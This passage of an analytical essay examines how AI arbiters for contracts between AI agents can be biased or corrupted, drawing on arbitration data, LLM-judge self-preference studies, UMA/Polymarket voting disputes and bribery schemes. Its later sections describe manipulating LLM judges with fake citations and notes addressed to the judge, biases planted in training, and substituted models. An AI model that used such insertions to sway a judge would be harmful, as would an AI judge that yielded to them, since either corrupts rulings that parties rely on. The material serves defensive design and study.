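| B shortlists, A picks | 967 | $370 |
| Random draw | 930 | $0 |

B does best when it makes the final choice from a list that A drew up without knowing how the candidates lean. A random draw gives B no advantage, provided that B didn't choose the five candidates. Appointment by an institution also protects A if the institution is neutral, but one that earns fees from hundreds of B's cases has a reason to please B. A can't adjust the price for a lean that only B knows about.

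Customers who bring claims against their stockbrokers face the same problem. Nearly all US brokerage contracts send disputes to arbitration run by the industry regulator FINRA. FINRA draws a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some names and ranks the others. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studies about 5,000 of these cases from 1998 to 2019. The firms have more arbitration experience than the average customer, and some reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike.

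The economists estimated how generous each arbitrator was, after adjusting for factors such as the allegations, the adviser's record, the place and the year. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, their strikes would cancel out, and an arbitrator's friendliness to either side wouldn't affect who got the case. In the 536 cases for which the economists had the original random lists, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. Customers with a specialist lawyer got arbitrators whose awards were about eight points higher than those of arbitrators in cases where customers represented themselves.

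The pattern also appears beyond stockbrokers, in consumer and employment arbitration. Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect* summarises earlier research on awards in these areas, which found that companies that arbitrate more than once have higher win rates than those that do so only once, even after controlling for other factors. That research had not established whether experience was the cause.

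Egan and colleagues then built a model of the whole system. They estimate that choosing arbitrators without any input from the parties would raise the average award by $60,000, or eight percentage points of the amount claimed. About 60% of this increase comes from removing the firms' advantage in using strikes, and the other 40% from removing competition among the arbitrators, who earn money only when the parties choose them. Since the firms are the ones who know the arbitrators' records, every arbitrator has a reason to lean slightly towards them, which shifts the whole pool in the firms' favour. An informed customer can strike the worst arbitrators, but the rest still lean towards the firms.

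Some reforms that look helpful would therefore hurt customers. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay lowers the average award by $45,000 because it makes being selected more valuable to them. Giving each side more strikes also hurts customers. In 2007 FINRA instead limited each side to four strikes per list, after which the firms' advantage fell by more than half. The $60,000 estimate depends on assumptions about what arbitrators would do without these incentives, but the 50% gap comes from comparing arbitrators on the same lists.

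AI arbiters could develop the same bias. A developer that charges per ruling would earn more from a model that sellers like to put in their templates. A might compare all the models and still find that they all favour sellers.

### Rehearsing the dispute before signing

A and B can test a model before they accept it, as with Hall's arbiter for prediction markets. The law firm Dechert already suggests that lawyers consider trying a simulator of the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. At two cents a ruling, running 1,000 mock disputes on each of five candidate models would cost $100.

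Cheap testing could reduce B's advantage over A, since A no longer needs years of experience to learn how a candidate rules. B would still have some advantage, because $100 of testing costs A 1% of the price of its only deal, while B can spread that cost over 100 buyers at $1 each. B also has an archive of real reports to test with, which A may lack.

B can therefore run larger tests, which reveal smaller differences. If a model rules for buyers 10% of the time, 100 mock disputes will measure that rate to within about six percentage points either way, while 10,000 will measure it to within about 0.6. B can also test each type of incident separately. It might then propose a model that counts fairly overall but splits stolen-password incidents, B's most common kind. A would probably not notice this in a short trial of mixed cases.

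### Arbiters related to one of the parties

A and B would normally have their agents write the statements that the arbiter reads. If B's agent and the arbiter come from the same developer, the arbiter may find B's statement more convincing because of how it is written.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this kind of preference in four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A larger model from each family compared answers written by smaller models from all four, making 9,312 judgments in all. Because a good writer wins often under any judge, the researchers compared the same writer's results under different judges. Gemma's answers, for example, received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three. The advantage of having a judge from the same family ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for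 Gemma, and averaged 6.7.

Familiarity may explain much of the judges' bias toward their own model family. They found text from that family easier to predict, and controlling for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. But the judges were older models and rather inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed their verdicts 55% of the time, a much bigger problem than the family bias.

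Other research suggests that earlier studies exaggerated models' preference for their own work. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges chose the substitute almost as often as their own answer. On average, this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in four earlier experiments, though some judges still had a clear bias.

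With newer models, the label on a text may matter more than its origin. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that placed at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The remaining judges showed no overall preference for their own selections when they weren't told who had made them. But calling a selection "your own" raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with attributing it to "another language model", regardless of who had made it. In a follow-up on research proposals, the same labels shifted overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

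A and B can avoid the labelling effect without any drawback by removing the models' names from everything the arbiter reads. They can also ask a safer kind of question. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much less self-preference when a judge checked an answer against a stated criterion than when it picked the better of two answers. The arbiter should therefore decide whether there was one incident or three, not which statement is better argued.

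Some bias remains even with a clear criterion. On a coding test, where running the programs showed whether they worked, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. That ratio is based on few errors, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the results correctly. For the two Claude models tested, the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8.

A shared developer is at least easy to discover, whereas shared training data can stay hidden. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on those answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against each other. In one comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini each judged two copies of Mistral, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's. A copy's win rate was about 24% higher, in relative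 terms, under the judge that wrote its training answers than its average under both judges. The figure was about 9% when the judges were different models from the same series as those that wrote the answers. When GPT-4o and Llama wrote the training answers, there was almost no effect.

The judges could not pick out their own students' writing much better than chance, so asking a candidate whether it recognises B's agent would be of little use. A small program trained to identify the source was right 82% of the time. The bias was generally stronger on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, which makes it a concern in a dispute over what "distinct" means. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that a judge's training data and the style of an answer both affect self-preference.

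These connections leave few independent candidates. The ten models that Chae and colleagues tested came from nine developers. If A runs on Claude and B on GPT, seven developers remain. Two of those made the models that, as judges, barely distinguished between story selections, which leaves five. Any of the five may have trained its model on text from Claude or GPT, and most developers don't publish enough about their training data for A and B to find out.

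### Making the choice fairer

A and B could start by testing the candidates together, so that both see the same results. They could use their reference cases as questions, but twelve cases are too few to distinguish a good model from an excellent one. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 28% chance of getting all twelve right. The cases also cover only situations in which A and B already agree.

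Testing a candidate for bias takes more cases, but A and B don't need to agree on the right answers. They can write up each mock dispute twice. In one version, A's model argues for the buyer and B's model for the seller, and in the other they swap sides. If the candidate tends to rule for whichever side B's model argues, either it is biased toward that model's writing or B's model writes better arguments.

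To tell these apart, they need a comparison judge unrelated to either model. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, uses such a judge and flags a bias only if the candidate differs from it in the expected direction by more than chance would explain. Reliably detecting a seven-point difference between the two versions would take roughly 800 rulings on each, which would cost about $32 per judge at two cents a ruling.

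The parties could also hide the candidates' names until they have decided which ones are acceptable. This prevents them from judging a model by its developer's reputation, but not from using private knowledge, because B could recognise a candidate by comparing its answers with earlier tests. A random draw among the candidates that pass would remove most of B's advantage. It would also avoid the main drawback of an unscreened draw, which is that the parties may get a model neither wants. Stone's protocol holds the draw after a dispute has begun. If the parties hold it before signing instead, they can examine the chosen model further and adjust the price.

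Disclosure can cover the arbiter's exact version, its developer, and the models that A and B use. Ast, George and Dean recommend recording the model and version, much as arbitrators must already disclose conflicts of interest. A clause could also require both sides to share their private test results, but A could not check that B had shared all of them.

Where developers don't disclose their training data, the models' errors can be some evidence of a connection. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimate how often two independent models would fail the same questions, given how hard the questions are. They then look for shared failures beyond that estimate, giving the most weight to easy questions, which independent models should rarely both fail. They found significant links among 18 models from six families,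 and models acting as judges were more likely to endorse wrong answers from models they were more strongly linked to. A and B could run this check on a candidate and both of their own models. Even if they found no link on exam questions, the candidate might still share one model's errors about how to count break-ins.

Telling the arbiter to be fair is unlikely to help much. Li and colleagues tried several corrections on GPT-4, using comparisons that people had already judged, and measured how much more often it wrongly favoured a related model than an unrelated one. The gap was 17.8 percentage points without correction and 18.3 with a changed prompt. Adjusting the scores using a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3. Rewriting the answers didn't reduce the gap in this test, but in another, removing differences of style halved the bias for one pair of judges. A and B could have an unrelated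 model rewrite both statements in the same plain style, though they would need to check that it didn't change the arguments.

A right to challenge the arbiter lets A and B act on what they discover. If the grounds for a challenge are vague, the side that expects to lose is likely to use them. The clause could instead set a measurable limit, such as a five-point bias in the swapped-sides test, and require any challenge to be made before either side files a dispute. It should also cover changes the parties make later. If A's principal moves A to a model from the arbiter's developer halfway through the agreement, B should have a few days to object, even though the arbiter hasn't changed.

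The two sides could also build the arbiter together by writing its prompt jointly and each contributing half of its examples. Both would know how it was meant to interpret "distinct", and neither could claim that the other had supplied the judge. They would probably do better to put the examples in the prompt than to train a model on them. Li and colleagues found that training the smaller models on the large models' answers produced the 24% effect, but the bias disappeared when such answers were given as examples in a prompt instead. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment changed the models being judged rather than the judges. If A and B train an arbiter, people should write the examples, because text from B's agent could pass on the preferences that the parties are trying to keep out.

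Training and testing a special model makes little sense for one $10,000 agreement. A trade association of buyers and sellers could do it once for thousands of agreements. A first-time buyer like A would then have an organisation on its side that knows the arbiter's record as well as B does.

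## How an arbiter can be corrupted

An arbiter that serves thousands of agreements also attracts people who want to corrupt it. A ruling is corrupt if something outside the record decides it, such as a bribe, a bet or a secretly altered model. Against people who do this for profit, an arbiter is safe only while

C > G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ

Here C is the cost of corrupting the arbiter, and each G is the gain from one ruling the corruptor could then sway. UMA built its oracle around this inequality. Its documentation equates C with the price of 51% of the tokens used to vote, so all the tokens used to vote must together be worth more than twice the total gain.

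### Why $1,400 understates the prize

If A and B were the arbiter's only customers, the arbiter would be safe as long as corrupting it cost $1,500. But suppose 2,000 agreements use the same arbiter, each with $1,400 in dispute over the same word. Whoever controls the arbiter can move $2.8 million. B alone, with 100 buyers on one template, could gain $140,000 from a single ruling on "distinct".

A deposit can hide this problem. Suppose the arbiter posts $5,000, which it forfeits if it gives a corrupt ruling. The deposit exceeds what a corruptor could gain from three disputes like this one ($4,200), but not from four ($5,600). The parties to each agreement may still think the whole $5,000 protects them.

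*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) turns this into two conditions that a program can check before a vote. First, if an attacker needs a fraction α of the votes and could gain G, voters must stake at least G/α on the question. At UMA's 65% threshold, a potential gain of $1,400 requires about $2,154 in stakes. Second, the same money can't count toward more than one question. A voter with $1,000 could supply the $600 needed for either of two questions, but not for both. The paper proves that when both conditions hold, no group of voters can profit from a false ruling, provided that a later review catches the ruling and confiscates the stakes behind it.

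They also checked 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets against the value of UMA's staked tokens at the time. They treated the money in positions that had not yet paid out as the possible gain from controlling the vote. This gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed for control in 24 markets, fewer than one in a hundred. But that count considers each market separately, while UMA's own rule adds up the possible gains across all markets.

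All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026, according to the Barron's article *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). Even if every token took part, UMA's rule would cover a combined gain of only $23 million, half that value. Market Briefs puts the amount at stake in a year of UMA disputes at roughly $5 billion. Those disputes were spread over time, and no attacker could have won the whole sum, but a few large markets open in the same week could together exceed $23 million. A 2025 survey of prediction markets, also titled *SoK*, adds that a successful attack may lower the token's price, which makes the next attack cheaper.

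The prize for corrupting the arbiter can also grow without the parties noticing. UMA's *Known Issues* describes "parasitic" contracts, which use the oracle's answers without registering with it, so nobody includes them in the total. Someone could likewise open a betting market on whether the arbiter will count the password break-ins as one incident or three. A trader might then bet $50,000 on the outcome of a $1,400 dispute without A or B knowing.

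### Voters with money on the answer

Token holders who vote on a dispute may already have bet on its outcome, so an arbiter can be corrupted without an attacker buying tokens. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in May, analysed UMA's voters. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the findings. The analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

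Devor, in Barron's, found conflicts in a larger share of cases. In a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period, 36 (72%) included voters with active bets on the market, and in every case those voters voted the way they had bet. The two newspapers probably linked wallets to accounts differently, which may explain the gap between 20% and 72%.

Honest voters could also produce the perfect match between bets and votes, because someone who thinks that Zelenskyy wore a suit will bet on "Yes" and then vote "Yes". One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had a stake in, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point, since people who follow a subject closely enough to judge it well are often the ones who bet on it. But a person with money on the answer is less likely to change their mind during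 the debate, and nobody else can tell whether they would have changed it without the bet.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had been "meaningless to the final resolution" because they were too few to change any result. His reply answers the charge only if votes don't influence each other. In a market on whether Donald Trump had talked to Xi Jinping in March, a voter with roughly 10% of the voting power announced a "Yes" on Discord, and the price of "Yes" rose to 96.5% without any fresh news. Dozens of voters later switched to "No" after Polymarket published a clarification. If voters are trying to match the majority, a large holder's announcement can affect the result more than the holder's own tokens do.

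Polymarket replied that voters risk losing part of their stake, which creates "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome". At the 0.1% penalty, a voter with 10,000 tokens, worth about $5,100 in May, would lose about $5 for voting for the losing side. A $100 bet on the outcome would easily outweigh that loss. Polymarket's reply also covers only "verifiable" outcomes, which leaves out disputes over meaning. UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) reports that 98.6% of the oracle's answers went undisputed, but that figure doesn't measure how voters handle such disputes.

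The best-known case in which a large holder seems to have swung a vote is a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. Traders had put about $7 million into it. In March, before any qualifying agreement existed, someone proposed resolving it as "Yes". Others challenged the proposal, and Polymarket had said it was too early to resolve the market. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, one large holder then cast enough votes for "Yes" to decide the outcome.

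Polymarket admitted that the result went against its own clarification but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". Devor reports that it did refund traders in another case after disagreeing with a UMA vote. Outsiders can't be certain that the first vote was corrupt and not a stubborn misreading without knowing whether the holder had bet on "Yes". Either way, UMA penalized the voters who correctly said that no deal existed.

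### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An outsider can also pay voters. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that exploits the payments voters get for matching the majority. Suppose each voter on the password question earns $10 (P) for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber who wants the answer "one" publicly promises that if "three" wins, everyone who voted "one" will get $11 (P plus a small extra called epsilon). If "one" wins, the briber owes nothing.

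| This voter's choice | Most others vote "three" | Most others vote "one" |
|---|---|---|
| "Three" | $10 | $0 |
| "One" | $11 | $10 |

Voting "one" now pays more whatever the others do. If the voters choose the higher payment, "one" wins, the system pays them their $10, and the briber never has to pay the $11 bribes. The briber has to convince voters that the money exists. With 1,001 voters, at most 500 can be on the losing side, so a smart contract holding $5,500 would cover every possible payment. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues (2025) study a related threat to cryptocurrency validators, in which contracts can exchange a bribe for the promised behaviour cheaply and without either side trusting the other.

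The bribe can fail, and the briber then has to pay. Some voters will refuse it on principle. Buterin points out that bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory and has survived, possibly because attackers can't be sure enough miners would go along. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the plain voting game may be somewhat resistant to bribery. For example, B could respond with a matching promise to people who vote "three". Whichever answer won, one of the two bribers would owe money to the voters who lost.

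Even a bribe that voters collect whatever the result can cost far less than buying tokens. UMA shows why with a model in which a successful attack makes the token worthless. A small holder's vote almost never decides the result, so their choice has almost no effect on whether they suffer that loss. The bribe only has to beat the reward for honest voting. If everyone is honest, that reward is r per token. Honest voters share the whole pot, so the reward rises to 2r when voters holding half the tokens take the bribe. A bribe slightly above 2r per token is therefore enough.

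UMA's newer system has penalties as well as rewards, but the amounts are still small. For the voter with 10,000 tokens in the earlier example, a bribe of 13 tokens, or about $6.60, would outweigh the penalty and the lost reward. At that rate, bribing the holders of 65% of all UMA tokens would cost about $39,000, while buying those tokens would cost about $30 million at the May price. The $39,000 figure is a lower bound because it assumes that every holder is small and none cares about honesty.

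Spreading the tokens among more people wouldn't necessarily help. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that small miners on a blockchain can be bribed cheaply to support an attack because each barely affects the outcome and bears little of the damage. A holder with a tenth of UMA's tokens has much more to lose, so concentrated ownership gives some protection against bribes even though it makes conflicts of interest more dangerous.

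Several defences raise the price of a bribe, though all of them have gaps:

- **Appeals.** If the next round of voting decides who earns rewards in this one, a briber has to win every later round too. But a briber who pays outright to win one distant round gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to expect that result and vote for it. Buterin concludes that corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.
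- **Larger deposits.** Paul Sztorc proposed taking more from the minority the closer the vote is, up to the entire deposit at an even split. The bribe then has to exceed the deposit. Unfortunately, a close vote is also what an honest disagreement about a word looks like.
- **Secret votes.** Morgan (2025), in *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity*, repeats UMA's claim that its hidden ballots stop anyone from verifying a bribed vote. But a contract can simply wait for the reveal before it pays. Permanent secrecy would be stronger, but it would also have prevented Barron's from comparing votes with bets.
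- **Higher rewards.** UMA suggests that token holders could vote to raise the reward for honesty above any bribe on offer. They would have to do so before the disputed vote ended, and the briber could raise the offer again.
- **Splitting the token.** The prediction market Augur can, as a last resort, divide its token into one version for each answer. Users then choose which version to keep using, and bribed voters may be left with the worthless one. The $1,400 in A and B's escrow can't split in the same way, though, and if people honestly disagree about "distinct", both versions may keep their value.

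An attacker who is rich enough can get past the first four. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) notes that once an attacker is large enough to succeed, the attack costs nothing and the other participants gain by going along with it.

### Tampering with the sources

An honest arbiter will still give a corrupt ruling if someone has altered the source it relies on. Hall's article for a16z crypto describes a prediction market on who controlled territory in Ukraine. Its rules named one online map as the source, and someone allegedly edited the map to change the outcome. Since one edit could be enough, there was no need to bribe thousands of voters.

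Traders can corrupt a price feed by moving the underlying price just before a contract settles. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports on a working paper that examined about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on the price of bitcoin. The researchers found repeated bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before contracts settled. They estimate that this trading shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months. The average was only $80 per contract, less than most people would bother to dispute, but the gains added up across contracts that used the same kind of price feed. The researchers attribute the problem to the contracts' reliance on the price at a single moment, not to prediction markets in general.

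In the incident deal, B writes the reports that the arbiter reads, so B could describe one intrusion in language that suggests three. A's best protection is access to the underlying server logs. If the arbiter may also search the web for how security firms use "incident", either side could publish an official-looking glossary. Hall recommends relying on several independent sources, which makes it harder to plant a story. If A and B have chosen the meaning at signing as their standard, it is simpler to save copies of the permitted sources that day and put the hashes in the agreement, so that neither can plant a definition after the bill arrives.

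That doesn't work for "known malware", because the agents want its meaning to change as a list is updated. They could instead use the version of the list from a week before the dispute, or require two lists from unrelated publishers to agree.

### Tampering with the model

The people who control a language model might hold tokens or place bets whose value depends on its ruling, even though the model itself does not. Its developer could change the weights or the hidden instructions that accompany each question. The company that hosts it could do the same, or run a cheaper model under the same name. Whoever holds the arbiter's signing key could sign a ruling that the model never gave.

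*SoK*, the survey of agent commerce, tested how ERC-8183's escrow handles a bad approval. The escrow paid for all 12 pieces of work that didn't meet the terms when a single address had the power to approve work, but for none of them when a program first checked the work against an objective rule. The escrow worked correctly in both cases. Adding such a check can't help with the term "distinct", because no program can check it.

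Two kinds of check can at least show that the agreed model produced the ruling. Some processors can sign a statement of exactly which software they ran. *SoK* describes designs that use protected hardware to link a model's test results to the model that later answers questions, so A and B could confirm that the arbiter is the one they tested. The proof has to cover the prompt and any tools as well as the weights, and A and B have to trust the hardware's maker.

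The other check is to have several unrelated companies host the same pinned model and compare the answers. This is practical only if the developer publishes the weights or licenses them to more than one host. Honest hosts may occasionally disagree on a close question, because small hardware differences can change a model's output. A and B could therefore ask each host ten times and investigate only if one host's answers clearly differ from the others'.

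Neither check would reveal a bias that someone had planted during training. Hall considers this attack possible in theory but unattractive, because the attacker must act long before the dispute and can't be sure that the bias will work. That argument is convincing for a $1,400 dispute, but less so for a model that a whole industry uses as its arbiter, since the same effort could influence thousands of rulings. Pinning the model prevents anyone from adding a bias after signing, but it also preserves any bias that was already there.

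An easier method, which the parties themselves can use, is to add text to the evidence. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested how easily models' verdicts change when they judge answers. Adding fake citations, without changing the substance of an answer, altered about 30% of verdicts for every text-generating model tested, including Claude Opus with its reasoning mode on. The figure includes changes in either direction, so a party that invented a source couldn't rely on winning 30% more often. Still, the result suggests that the current practice of letting a model read whatever the parties submit is risky.

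Cruder insertions, such as a note addressed to the judge, often backfired. With one kind of note, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the model counted the note against the answer that contained it. Making the judge work through a checklist left most of the vulnerable models harder to sway with that kind of note, but it made one model easier to fool with another kind, raising the attack's success rate from 5.1% to 21.7%. A format that protects one model may therefore not protect the one A and B use.

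They could have a program check that every document cited in a statement exists and contains the quoted words, and remove any citation that fails. *SoK* describes a stricter option, in which the arbiter sees only facts in a standard form that neither side can embellish. That would work for a list of servers and break-in times, but it would exclude legitimate arguments about what the parties meant, and a dispute over meaning can hardly be settled without those.

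Text that misleads one model may also mislead the others on a panel. If n models have the same error rate and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, *SoK* gives their effective number as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.6, near the middle of the range Kota measured, three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and 1,500 are equivalent to fewer than 1.7. That range comes from ordinary mistakes, and the correlation under deliberate deception could be higher or lower.

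The survey concludes that buying votes and inducing errors are separate ways to corrupt any kind of arbiter, and that C in the inequality is the cost of the cheaper one. If a forged citation costs nothing and works often enough, doubling every voter's deposit does not make the arbiter safer.

### Defences against corruption and honest bias

An arbiter that favours sellers without any bad intent can cost A the same $1,400 as one that B has bribed. The honestly biased arbiter would give the same ruling if nobody had paid it, bet on it or interfered with it, so the many defences that rely on discovering misconduct don't work against it.

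| Defence | Against corruption | Against honest bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Deter it if someone can prove misconduct | Little use, and may punish an honest minority |
| Disclosure of bets and business ties | Reveals motives, if voters have to identify themselves | Helps only where the bias has a visible source |
| Several hosts | Expose one that changes the answer | None, because every copy has the same bias |
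| Proof of which model ran | Exposes a substituted model or prompt | None |
| Delayed payment | Gives people time to find a bribe or an edited source | None without an appeal |
| Appeal to humans | Adds people whom the corruptor must also reach | Can correct a bias that the humans don't share |

Stakes look like the strongest of these, but they are weakest in disputes over meaning. Suppose an attacker needs t votes, and each corrupt voter has a probability q of losing a bond of size b. *SoK* shows that the bond deters an attack worth g if

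b > g/(tq)

If B needs two of three arbiters to win $1,400, it can offer each a bribe of up to $700. To deter that, each arbiter's bond must exceed $1,400 if a corrupt arbiter has a 50% chance of losing it, or $7,000 if the chance is 10%. In a dispute over what "distinct" means, that chance may be close to zero, because a bribed vote for "three" looks just like a sincere one. No bond is large enough then, unless someone can prove the bribe itself. A public bribery contract would prove it, but a private payment probably wouldn't come to light.

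The same problem limits the protocol that Liu and colleagues propose. Voters' stakes stay locked after a ruling, anyone can post a bond to request a review by a more trusted body, and that body can confiscate the stakes behind a wrong answer. The protocol would be cheap to run. In simulations based on past disputes, rewards of at most about $480 attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that UMA's stakes could secure, even when checking an answer cost each voter $4 on average. But the security proof assumes that every question has a correct answer that voters can find from public evidence, and Liu and colleagues exclude questions with ambiguous terms.

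Their protocol also pays the winner immediately. The review can't reverse the payment, so the victims receive compensation from the confiscated stakes. Confiscation is hard to justify when the dispute is over a word, so A and B would do better to delay the payment. Keeping $1,400 in escrow for another week costs about $1.35 at 5% annual interest.

They also need to decide what would justify an appeal during that week. If an allegation of corruption is enough, the loser will always make one. The clause could require specific evidence, such as a hash that no longer matches, a host whose answers differ from the others', or a payment to someone who voted. Honest bias leaves no such traces, so an appeal against it would have to cite a reference case or paid invoice that contradicts the ruling, as with the panels of models.

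## What changes when the arbiter model is updated

An arbiter's rulings can change when its developer releases a new version of the model, even if nobody has bribed it or tampered with it. In the Kleros experiment, moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 changed 11 of 99 decisions. Several research teams studied this kind of change in 2026, mostly by having two versions of a model grade the same work.

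### Three ways a new version can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat a model that judges as a measuring instrument. Version v gives case x the score

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is the model's assessment of the case on each criterion, w is the weight it gives to each criterion, and b is an offset it adds to every case. The function g turns the total into a score, which rises as the total rises. An update can change w, b or g.

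Suppose A and B's arbiter scores a group of events from 0 to 100 on how separate they are, and counts them separately if the score is at least 50. The criteria might include how many servers were involved, how much time passed between the events and whether they had the same cause. This table gives invented scores for the version at signing and three possible updates.

| Events | At signing | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
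|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stolen password opens three servers | 55 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| One fraudulent email catches ten employees | 35 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Two intruders use one software flaw a week apart | 80 | 65 | 85 | 70 |
| One break-in sets off the same alert twice | 20 | 5 | 15 | 70 |

Update 1 changes only the offset b, which lowers every score by 15 points. As a result, the password break-ins now count as one incident. A and B can restore all four original rulings by lowering the cutoff from 50 to 35.

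Update 2 changes the weights w, which changes the order of the cases. At signing, the password break-ins looked more separate than the email, but now the email looks more separate. No cutoff can restore the old rulings, which split the password break-ins but not the email, because any cutoff low enough to split the break-ins now also splits the email.

In Update 3, g has become flat, so the scores no longer distinguish between cases. The arbiter counts everything separately, even two alerts set off by one break-in. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating after a change of origin, rescoring everything or keeping the old version after a change of order, and not using a version whose g is flat.

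### Five updates tested on research proposals

Zhang and Yang collected 348 research proposals based on papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, for which they also had human reviewers' scores. Old and new versions of three open models scored the proposals with the same prompt. The researchers fixed the exact weights and registered their analysis before each stage. They used 48 proposals as a small test set (12 sound, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and most of the rest as a wider pool. They later added two pairs of models through the developers' online services, where they could not fix the weights.

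The study tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. The table gives the average change in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores were.

| Update | On the 48 test proposals | On the wider pool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, within the noise |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
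| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not measured |

The direction of change was unpredictable, and the averages did not show the more serious changes. Qwen's change was mostly one of origin. Gemma's average on the wider pool barely moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the lowest third of proposals, as rated by human reviewers, and 0.43 more lenient on the highest third. An updated arbiter could likewise count fewer password incidents and more email incidents while its total stayed near 1,000.

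Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Anyone who read only the explanations would therefore have missed the problem. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores. The same version still distinguished good work from bad on a separate test with code, so the failure depended on the prompt and the task as well as the weights.

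Some changes in the ranking would have happened without an update, because a model can score the same proposal differently on a second run. Zhang and Yang measured this by running each version twice. An update replaced more of the top 30% of proposals than a second run of the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

They also tested whether a difference in knowledge explained the disagreement between versions. They gave both versions of each model, Qwen and Gemma, the same short list of facts about each proposal. Most of the gap remained, and their analysis ruled out an improvement of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. Irrelevant facts in the same format narrowed the gap at least as much as relevant ones, so the small improvement seems to have come from the format. Listing each proposal's defects narrowed the gap for Qwen, but not for Mistral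 in a follow-up test.

Two versions of an arbiter may therefore rule differently on the same record. But the experiment is a weak test of this, because the researchers deliberately left judgments out of the facts, and the facts covered only about 5% of the problems that human reviewers had found. An invoice that charged per server, and that A paid, bears directly on what "distinct" meant, so it might do more than those facts to keep two versions in agreement.

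### Larger changes in Claude and Gemini

For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, in November, before the conference had made its decisions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, rated 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers on the accept side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 10% of them on that side. The newer version moved 95 papers from accept to reject and none the other way.

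The share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 60 papers, and again no paper moved up. Chance variation can't explain drops this large, because when Guo reran the same models on a sample of 24 papers, at most five changed sides.

On that smaller sample, the accept share fell unevenly across successive versions of Opus, from 82% under Opus 4.6 to 46%, 54%, 17% and finally 12% under Opus 5.5. Human reviewers gave an accept rating in 31% of their reviews of these papers, so by that measure the model went from too lenient to too strict.

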